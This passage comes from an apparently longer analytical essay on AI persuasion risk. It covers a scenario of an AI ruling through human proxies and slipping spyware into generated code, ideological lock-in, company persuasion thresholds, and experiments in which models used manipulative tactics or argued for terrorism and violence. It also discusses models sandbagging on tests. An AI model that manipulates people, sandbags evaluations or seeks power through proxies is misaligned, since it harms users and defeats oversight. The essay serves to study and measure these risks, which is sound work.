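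The post's author expects the heads of AI companies to be the first targets. They got their jobs partly because they expected AI to turn out well, and people tend to think highly of what they helped create. The post discusses Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI. Altman has publicly shown interest in handing his job to an AI. An AI that controlled such a company could hide spyware in the code its models write for customers, and could reach almost a billion people through chat.

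The post gives only the author's impression of the two men's characters, and no evidence that an AI could control either of them. Persuading the chief executive would also achieve less than the author suggests, because many engineers would have to go along with an order to put spyware in customers' programs. If the AI already writes the code and nobody checks it, it could add the spyware without the chief executive's help.

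### Rivals, luck and disloyal dictators

The author's sceptical friend compares power to an efficient market and expects societies to push back. The author answers that revolutions are common, that a clever agitator can destabilise a calm society, and that AI may itself cause the necessary crisis by putting many people out of work.

Luck is harder to rule out. The author argues that Lenin and Hitler weren't just lucky, because they wrote down their plans years before carrying them out, and because such ruthless ambition is much more common among dictators than among other people. But nearly everyone who becomes a dictator must first have tried to, so dictators would tend to have plans and ambition even if luck decided which of them succeeded. Showing that planning works would require comparing dictators with the ambitious plotters who failed, and the author concedes that most plotters do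 fail.

Even a proxy who took power might not stay loyal to the AI. Papen could not control Hitler, for example. An AI would have more to offer a new ruler than Papen did, since it could run his surveillance and write his orders. But the ruler would have soldiers who could switch it off.

An AI that can't run an economy without people would gain little from winning, because it would depend on workers to keep its computers running. Its power would look much like that of a company head who persuades people to live by his values, as one reader of the post observed. But a country that ends up with a dictator has lost much of its ability to correct mistakes, even if the AI that helped him gains nothing. The post's scenario could therefore meet the yardstick of lasting damage without humans losing any control to AI.

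As the author describes it, the plan isn't a counterexample to the threshold claim, because the AI would already be superhuman at decision-making. The author asks how little persuasive skill a superintelligence would need, and choosing the right people, waiting years for a crisis and moving support between candidates all take excellent judgement.

Another reader of the post suggested that a likeable, "not-necessarily-smart" AI could be enough if it attracted several talented people who did the planning themselves. These people might introduce the AI to a politician who normally avoids computers, improve its abilities or discredit its opponents. The AI would mainly give people who were unhappy with the world a reason to work together and trust one another.

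There are faint signs of this. One person in Moore and colleagues' study got a chatbot to write a message that would preserve its personality despite the company's safeguards, then pasted the message into many conversations and kept improving it. This person was working on an AI's behalf, but that is far from a political conspiracy. The reader who proposed the idea also thought young professionals with technical skills, the most useful recruits, seemed unusually resistant to falling for chatbots.

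AI can also influence officials without having any plan. Another reader of *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive* describes a British case in which police banned Israeli fans from a football match. The police cited evidence that an AI had made up, including an earlier visit to Britain by the Israeli team that never happened, and the local police chief later resigned. The police might have banned the fans anyway, but the case shows that an AI needs little skill to get a falsehood into an official decision if nobody checks it. It also shows that people can discover such errors and that officials may lose their jobs over them.

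### Ordinary tools used for years

Barnes and Kokotajlo worried about a slower risk that doesn't require any AI to have aims of its own. Barnes observed that friends and partners probably influence people far more than advertisements do, but have limited time. Churches and parties can't give every member a friend who keeps them faithful, but AI could do so cheaply. AI tutors could also pass on a doctrine to children more exactly than parents and teachers do now.

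She expected the ideologies whose followers try hardest to spread them to benefit most. Parents would fear other people's AI and let their children use only systems that matched the family's views. In the extreme case, a society would split into groups that could no longer cooperate, or an authoritarian government would become impossible to remove.

This could happen even if nobody set out to deceive, because it is cheaper to train AI to persuade than to explain things correctly. Developers can ask people in a few minutes whether an answer convinced them, but may need an expert to check whether it was true. Barnes calculated that $100 million would pay for 30 million ten-minute conversations at $20 an hour, each providing data on what persuaded the listener. In the scenario she considered central, assistants learn to give strong arguments for whatever the user already thinks and weak ones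 for the other side, because that gets the best ratings.

Kokotajlo expected movements to use persuasive tools on their own members first, to make them more committed. Large movements would have more money and data, so their tools would improve faster, and the world might have fewer and more powerful ideologies as a result. He feared this would make wars more likely and leave societies worse at noticing new dangers, including those from AI. He gave a 5% chance that this problem would be more important than misaligned AI.

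He also thought that Barnes paid too much attention to exotic possibilities such as companion bots. In a comment on her essay, he described a more mundane future in which censorship becomes a hundred times cheaper and propaganda twice as effective. If an hour a week of one-sided media had moved people by 2 percentile points along the political spectrum before, a figure he made up for illustration, it would now move them by 4. Someone at the 50th percentile who watched five hours a week would end up at the 70th instead of the 60th. None of this requires an AI that persuades better than a good human propagandist.

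### Why the effects might not cancel out

Small changes in loyalty can have large effects over time. Suppose a movement loses 5% of its members each year and recruits new ones equal to 4% of its size. After 20 years, it will have shrunk by 18%. If AI cuts the yearly loss to 3%, it will have grown by 22%.

If every movement has the same tools, they can't all grow this way, because fewer people leave their old movement and become available to join others. But the average member still stays for 33 years instead of 20. Rival efforts to stop people from changing their minds reinforce each other, unlike rival election campaigns, which can cancel each other out. One of Kokotajlo's readers similarly suggested that the number of ideologies might stay the same while each became stickier, and Kokotajlo agreed that he may have been wrong to emphasise the number.

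Another reader doubted that AI makes the situation worse overall. Education also makes people better at arguing, and few consider that a threat. This reader argued that what matters is people's skill at persuasion relative to the other skills that shape the future, and AI may improve those too. Kokotajlo replied that technology may now be changing faster than ideas can adapt to it. AI can also weaken beliefs, as in the conversations with GPT-4 about conspiracy theories. But those conversations were designed to do that, and a movement that wants to keep its members would be unlikely to offer them.

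Barnes raised the most serious objections herself. People have often feared that new media would ruin public reasoning, but she thought they had mostly been wrong and that social media probably hasn't made people more polarised. She also noted that only about 5% of Americans switched their party leaning between 2011 and 2017. If so few people change sides anyway, tools that harden opinions would change little. However, a democracy may depend on those few to remove a bad government, so it could matter if even half of them stopped switching.

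### How the forecasts look in 2026

In 2021, Barnes wrote optimistic and pessimistic scenarios for the next five years. In the pessimistic one, 30% of young single people regularly use an AI romantic companion. In the optimistic one, about 5% of the population uses romantic chatbots, and most of those users are embarrassed about it. The British survey's results are closer to the optimistic scenario if we count only apps designed for companionship, but Barnes didn't foresee how many people would use a general assistant for emotional support. She also imagined a law keeping romantic chatbots away from children. Character.AI, a company whose users chat with invented characters, has since announced that it would end open-ended role-play for under-18s.

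The incentives she described seem to be at work. Kirk and colleagues rated 100 leading models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that newer ones did more to form relationships with users, with ratings rising by about one point a year on a ten-point scale. This could have happened without anyone intending it, because companies train models on what people like in short conversations, and the trial suggests that people like warmth more at first than after a month.

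There is much less evidence of the social damage that she and Kokotajlo feared. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, finds little evidence so far of anyone using conversational AI for malicious persuasion on a large scale, though it says this may change. Its finding concerns malicious use, so it doesn't rule out a gradual effect from assistants that merely agree with everyone. Researchers would struggle to detect such an effect because almost everybody now lives among people who use AI, which leaves no unaffected population for comparison.

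### Which of these would refute the threshold claim?

Attachment to ordinary chatbots has already done terrible harm to some people, but not to a whole society. For that attachment to change an election, the owner of a popular chatbot would have to slant it and get away with it. The plan for an AI to rule through human proxies assumes a superintelligence, and nobody has seen it work with a likeable but unremarkable AI.

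Slow change in belief is the best candidate for a major risk that requires only lesser abilities. It needs only tools that hold people's attention and tell them what they want to hear. These tools already exist, and the change could permanently weaken a society's ability to correct its mistakes. Even if the harm came from the companies and movements using the tools, it would still count against the threshold claim, because that claim also covers AI that obeys its owners. But until the harm occurs, this is only a possible counterexample.

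Barnes thought that persuasive tools would take several years to have much effect and would therefore matter only if AI developed fairly slowly. If AI becomes superhuman at decision-making in the meantime, any harm that appears afterwards will technically fit the claim that major harm comes only after AI passes that threshold, even if weaker systems caused all of it.

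## How to tell whether the threshold is near

To avoid discovering the threshold only after AI influence has done major harm, some AI companies have written down how persuasive or manipulative a model may become before they add safeguards or hold back its release. The European Union also has its own rules. These thresholds are hard to compare because some concern a model's ability, others how people use it, and others its effects in the world.

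### Thresholds on paper

In December 2023, OpenAI set out four levels of persuasion risk, based on what kind of persuasion a model could supply at almost no cost. A low-risk model could match a low-quality human-written article, and a medium-risk model could match an op-ed in a reputable newspaper or a conversation with a typical person. A high-risk model would be as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent" and could dramatically affect elections. A critical-risk model would be irresistibly persuasive, which OpenAI called superhuman. OpenAI planned to release a model only if it scored medium or lower with safeguards in place, and to stop developing it if it still scored critical.

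On this scale, AI becomes a danger to elections one level below superhuman, so OpenAI's 2023 view conflicts with the threshold claim. But OpenAI called its levels speculative, and the high level would have been very hard to test, because nobody knows how far a great national leader would move a stranger's opinion in a ten-minute text chat. AI has outperformed champion debaters in such chats, which puts it above the medium level, but that result isn't enough to tell how close it is to the high level.

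OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a risk category in April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company now tracks only risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or irremediable. The announcement doesn't specify which criteria persuasion fails, but the definitions in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) suggest it may fall short on severity and on the last criterion. A severe harm must kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars, so a stolen election would count only if it had consequences on that scale. A slow loss of trust in newspapers and experts is not instantaneous, and people could dispute whether it is irremediable. Persuasion has a better claim to be net new, because the definition includes outcomes that were impossible at the same scale or cost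 with the tools of 2021, when a personal conversation with every voter was unaffordable.

OpenAI now deals with persuasion by setting rules for how models should behave, restricting the use of its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigating misuse. It has replaced a threshold for ability with limits on use, so a new model could be far more persuasive than the last without triggering any action under the framework. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which contains the behaviour rules, warns that the company's production models "do not yet fully reflect" it. The framework still covers persuasion only as part of OpenAI's research into the risk that a model could carry out a long series of harmful actions by itself, including tricking people where necessary.

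Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a broader matter for society and regulators. The blogger thezvi was more critical in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, where he said he had considered including persuasion one of the best things about the 2023 version and noted that similar frameworks at other companies lacked it.

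Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), a model reaches the critical capability level for harmful manipulation if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, and if this could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. This definition is nearly circular because it defines the ability partly by the harm it would do. It doesn't specify what test result would show that a model is manipulative enough to do severe harm.

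Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, keeps the same wording and still calls the threshold exploratory. It recommends somewhat stronger protection against theft of such a model, including by insiders. Google doesn't recommend the most costly security, because it expects harm from manipulation to develop slowly and society to be able to defend itself. Version 3.1 also adds lower thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe. These cover AI that might escape human control and weapons such as biological ones, but not manipulation. Google sets "alert thresholds" slightly below its critical levels to give itself time to prepare, but the framework contains no figure for manipulation.

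Google's manipulation threshold covers only people who misuse a model. An assistant that turned a politician against an adviser without anyone directing it to would fall under a different threshold, the one for models that can get round human oversight. Google may also treat the existence of equally capable public models with weaker safeguards as a reason to release its own, since one more adds little risk. This is reasonable for a single company, but if every company did the same, very manipulative models could become common without any one release seeming to matter.

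According to *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, the European Union's AI Act and voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI both define harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes. Article 5 of the Act prohibits subliminal techniques and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities only if they cause significant harm or are likely to. A regulator can apply this rule to any system, however weak, which helps if lesser abilities are enough to do damage, but the regulator has to wait for the harm or predict it.

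| Threshold | Operative words | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, high level, 2023 | "country-wide change agent" | Ability |
| OpenAI, critical level, 2023 | "convince almost anyone" | Ability |
| OpenAI since April 2025 | Restrictions on "political campaigning or lobbying" | Use |
| Google, 2025 and 2026 | "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" | Ability, defined partly by its likely effect |
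| EU AI Act, Article 5 | "cause or are likely to cause" significant harm | Effect |

Anthropic and Meta have also discussed manipulation or related subjects in documents about their models. A company can publish a measurement without setting a threshold, so it can report that its model is very persuasive and release it anyway. If thezvi was right, neither company's safety framework covered persuasion in April 2025.

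### How often a model manipulates and how often it succeeds

Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro in nine experiments on public policy, investment and health, with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants rated their opinion from 0 to 100 and then learned more about the subject in one of three ways. Some read cards that favoured one side. Others chatted for at least five turns with an AI that had a hidden goal, such as getting them to support a policy, and was told not to deceive them. The rest chatted with an AI that had the same kind of goal and was told to use manipulative tactics. Everyone then rated their opinion again and chose whether to act on it, for example by giving up part of their bonus.

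The researchers counted eight manipulative tactics in the conversations about policy, including appeals to fear or guilt, false urgency, and attempts to make people doubt their own perception. The AI used at least one in 30.3% of its replies when told to manipulate, and in 8.8% when given only a goal. But manipulating more than three times as often made little difference to how many people changed their minds. The table, calculated from the study's counts, shows how many of the people who began on the other side switched sides.

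| Subject | Read cards | Talked to AI with only a goal | Talked to AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Investment | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

Health was the only topic on which the manipulative version of the AI clearly won over more people than the other version. The differences on policy and investment could easily be due to chance. The researchers conclude that testers must separately measure how often a model manipulates (its propensity) and how often it succeeds (its efficacy).

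The study compares AI with a set of cards, not with a human manipulator, so it can't show that AI is superhuman in any sense. The results also depend on how persuasive the cards are. Google DeepMind's *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) says the AI was least effective on health. That is true relative to the cards, but the manipulative AI persuaded a larger share of people on health than on policy. The health cards were more persuasive than the others, perhaps because participants thought they were reading real customers' opinions.

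The success rate also doesn't measure successful manipulation alone. Someone who changed sides may have responded to a good argument in one message and ignored the scaremongering in the next. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change of mind, while attacks on outsiders and attempts to sow distrust of other sources were associated with more. This doesn't show that appeals to fear don't work, since the AI may have turned to them when people resisted.

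Changed opinions didn't always lead to action. About 15% of people who talked to either version of the AI about policy gave money to a campaign that matched their final view, compared with 12% of those who read cards, a difference that could be due to chance. In the investment experiments, 62% of people who talked to the manipulative AI put some of their bonus into their chosen strategy, compared with 52% of those who read cards.

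Another AI model counted the manipulative tactics. It agreed with experts on 95% of clear examples but with human raters on only 57% of a set of difficult ones. The experts and raters didn't agree with each other on the difficult examples either. So the finding that instructions to manipulate greatly increased manipulation is more reliable than the exact figure of 30.3%.

### Willingness to persuade people towards harm

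A persuasive model does less damage if it refuses to help people who want to misuse it. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research organisation FAR.AI, measured how willing leading models are to help with harmful persuasion. The researchers told the models to argue for 600 claims, ranging from "cake is better than pie" to the claim that the listener should kidnap people for ransom. A second model played the listener, and a third judged whether each message was an attempt to persuade.

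All the models argued for the harmless opinions, and many also argued for harmful ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro tried to recruit the simulated listener for ISIS, and GPT-4o-mini argued for attacking strangers in a crowd with a wrench. Claude 4 Opus, one of the more cautious models, still tried to persuade the listener in about 30% of cases on the most ethically fraught topics. GPT-4o refused between 10% and 40% of the time on clearly harmful topics. After the researchers trained it on harmful examples to remove its safeguards, it almost never refused.

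These numbers measure how models respond to bad requests. That matters if the danger comes from a terrorist group using a model, but the numbers are little help in assessing a model that acts unprompted on aims of its own. Willingness can also change quickly. After Kowal and colleagues told Google about their findings, the latest version of Gemini 2.5 became more than 50 percentage points less willing to persuade people on extreme topics. It would presumably still have been about as persuasive if someone had removed the new safeguards.

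Using a simulated listener may also have affected the results. Google DeepMind's researchers also tested their AI with simulated listeners. When told to manipulate, it used manipulative tactics in 64.5% of its replies, more than double the rate in its conversations with people. The researchers think simulated participants probably behave differently from real ones. They could also give the AI harsher instructions when no real person would read its replies.

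### Why one score is not enough

Suppose one model attempts harmful manipulation in 1% of its conversations and succeeds in 10% of those attempts. A second model attempts it in half of its conversations but succeeds only 2% of the time. The second model manipulates people in 1% of its conversations, compared with 0.1% for the first, although a test of success rates would make it look five times safer. But if the first model has a hundred times as many conversations, it does more harm overall.

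A score also depends on the task and on the listeners. Google DeepMind's researchers found that success in one subject did not predict success in another. They also found significant differences between Indian participants and those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. A company that tested its model only on American voters could badly misjudge its effect on investors in Mumbai.

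Even perfect conversation tests would miss the conditions that make influence dangerous, such as how many people use the same assistant and whether anyone checks what it tells them. Assessing those conditions requires at least five measurements. No institution uses the set below, and the levels that would raise concern are rough judgements.

| Measurement | Indicator | Reading that would raise concern | How it can mislead |
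|---|---|---|---|
| Ability against named humans | The AI's effect minus that of a stated group of people who have the same task, time and materials | The AI equals the best people at the particular task that the harm requires | The test may hold back the AI or the humans |
| Reach | The share of the relevant people who pay attention to the AI on the subject, and for how long | The AI could change the outcome even at the success rate it has shown in tests | Companies count accounts or messages, which are not the same as attention |
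| Dependence on one or few models | The share of people's advice that comes from each underlying model | Fewer than two effective sources | Several brands may run on one model, and separate models may make the same mistakes |
| Ability to check advice | The share of deliberately planted errors that people catch before they act | People miss most of the errors, or catch fewer each year | People who expect a test are unusually alert |
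| Strength of opposing sources | The share of the AI's effect that remains after people hear a competent reply | Most of the effect remains, or no independent source could reply in time | In an experiment everyone hears the reply, but in real life many people never do |

If people use the AI for advice, the first measurement should include the quality of its decisions, compared with those of the people the leader would otherwise ask.

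For elections, the reach that should cause concern depends on the expected margin. To reverse a margin *m*, an AI that talks with a share *r* of voters must change the votes of a fraction *m*/(2*r*) of them. If it changes the votes of 1 in 25 of the voters it talks with, it can reverse a margin of half a percentage point by talking with slightly more than 6% of voters.

The number of effective sources is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares. If people get 70% of their advice from one model, 20% from a second and 10% from a third, the sum is 0.54 and the number of effective sources is about 1.9. It is below two, despite there being three models, because most of the advice comes from one of them. To find out whether the models share errors, a tester could ask them all the same difficult questions and count how often they give the same wrong answer.

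Planting errors in an AI's work is the best way to measure how carefully people check it, because people often think they are more careful than they are. In a real office, somebody would have to know where every planted error was and correct it before it did damage. The errors should include slanted summaries as well as wrong numbers, because slanted summaries are harder to catch and are what a clever manipulator would use.

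Averaging the five readings would be a mistake, because a high score for ability doesn't make up for a lack of reach. For example, a very persuasive AI that nobody talks to is harmless. The most worrying combination is high reach and dependence with weak checking and opposition. If the threshold claim is right, even that combination should not lead to major harm while the AI's ability remains below the best human level.

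### A campaign chatbot and a cabinet's assistant

Imagine a party that expects to lose an election by one percentage point. It builds a chatbot that outperforms its best canvassers and changes 1 vote in 25 in trials. The party texts every voter, and 1.5% reply. To win, the party needs half a percent of all voters to switch sides, which is one in three of those who reply. Voters get their news from many places. Few of them check what the chatbot tells them, but journalists collect its messages and publish the false ones. A rival party has a similar chatbot, and hearing the other side halves the first chatbot's effect.

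The chatbot is nowhere near winning the election because it reaches far too few people, although its ability alone would be alarming. Its poor score on checking matters less because journalists do some of the checking.

Now suppose that the company behind a popular messaging app agrees to include the chatbot, and 20% of voters talk to it. The party then needs to change only 1 in 40 of those voters' votes, and its chatbot can change 1 in 25. If the rival's chatbot reaches the same voters and halves the effect to 1 in 50, the party still narrowly loses. If the company refuses to include the rival's chatbot, the party wins. The chatbot is no more persuasive than before, so repeating the original test would not reveal the danger. An election authority would learn more from asking the company whether both parties can use the app on the same terms.

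The second case is a cabinet of twelve ministers who share an AI assistant with their staff. In tests, the assistant persuades people about as well as an ordinary civil servant, and its advice is about as good as a senior official's. Both results are below the levels in the threshold claim, so a developer who looked only at the assistant's conversation scores would see little reason for concern.

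The other readings are much worse. All the ministers use the assistant every day, so its reach is complete. Nine in ten of their briefing papers pass through it, which leaves 1.2 effective sources. In a drill, officials put 20 errors into the papers, and the ministers' offices catch six. The finance ministry's economists, who used to challenge other departments' figures, now prepare their objections with the same assistant. The national audit office works independently but publishes its reports a year later.

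These readings show that if the assistant were slanted, or wrong about something important, little would stop the error from becoming policy. They don't show that it is doing harm. It may be honest, and its advice may be better than what the ministers had before. The drill is also too small to give a precise catch rate. Catching six of 20 errors is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 12% and 54%, though even at 54%, nearly half of the errors would be missed.

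The cabinet could keep the same assistant but have a small team write its own briefings from the original documents, without AI, on the most important decisions and a random sample of the others. This would give ministers a second account that might disagree with the assistant's, and comparing the two would show how often the assistant leaves out something important. Repeated drills would show whether the offices were getting better or worse at catching errors.

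The threshold claim would be false if an assistant like this one led a country into disaster. It would become more credible if many cabinets used such assistants for years without serious harm, although some of those cabinets might just have been lucky.

### What the tests miss

Researchers can't ethically test the most harmful kinds of persuasion on people. Google DeepMind's researchers invented the investment funds, food supplements and charities in their experiments, so nobody lost savings or took a dangerous pill. Afterwards, they explained the deception to participants and used a quiz to check that participants had understood. King writes that the laboratory is looking for ethical ways to study higher stakes, such as conversations about deeply held personal beliefs. It also plans to test audio, video and AI that can take actions, none of which the 2026 study covered.

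Kowal and colleagues avoided the ethical problem by measuring attempts at persuasion instead of success. They argue that even a low success rate matters for the most serious crimes, and ordinary experiments are bad at detecting low rates. If an AI tried to talk 1,000 volunteers into a crime and none agreed, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000, which would be 30,000 people among ten million users. Because researchers can't run such a test, they have to guess from milder cases, such as selling a supplement, which may not show whether a model could recruit a terrorist.

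Tests can also underestimate a model when testers don't bring out its full abilities. Google warns in its framework that other people may put significantly more effort into this than a company does when assessing risk. The health experiments may be an example. Participants who talked to the AI that had only a goal rated its knowledge at 2.8 out of 5 on health, compared with 4.3 on policy. The researchers suspect that the model's built-in safeguards made it a duller conversation partner on medical subjects. Someone who removed the safeguards, as Kowal and colleagues did with GPT-4o, might get much better results. In 2023 OpenAI planned to address this by testing versions of its models trained for the misuse in question, which is probably the right approach for persuasion too.

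A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. OpenAI's 2025 framework calls this sandbagging if the model's answers in a test differ significantly from its performance under real conditions. Persuasion tests are probably easy to recognise, because few ordinary users give a model a secret goal and then ask it to push a stranger towards an imaginary investment fund. A model could appear safe by arguing badly or avoiding manipulative tactics until the test was over. OpenAI proposes finding a testing method that overcomes sandbagging, or else assuming a cautious upper limit for the model's ability. The second option would be hard to apply to persuasion, because nobody knows where the upper limit lies.

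Test results also arrive late. Google published its safety report on Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, but the figures on how often the model manipulated people appeared only in March 2026. The researchers later corrected some of those results after finding an error in how they had filtered the data. By the time Kowal and colleagues published their test of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much less willing version already existed. The delay would be longer still for the gradual effects of a companion or an adviser, because a year-long trial can't finish until the model is at least a year old.

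Google tries to allow for this with its alert thresholds, and it reassesses a new version of a model if the model's abilities have grown enough to matter. But a phone company could make an assistant the default on a hundred million phones without changing the assistant's abilities. Under Google's framework, a model below every threshold counts as an acceptable risk however many people use it, though Google also monitors models after release. A government, a university or a newspaper could fill part of this gap by surveying how many people consult the same assistant, or by running a drill with planted errors, without waiting for a developer to give it access to an unreleased model.
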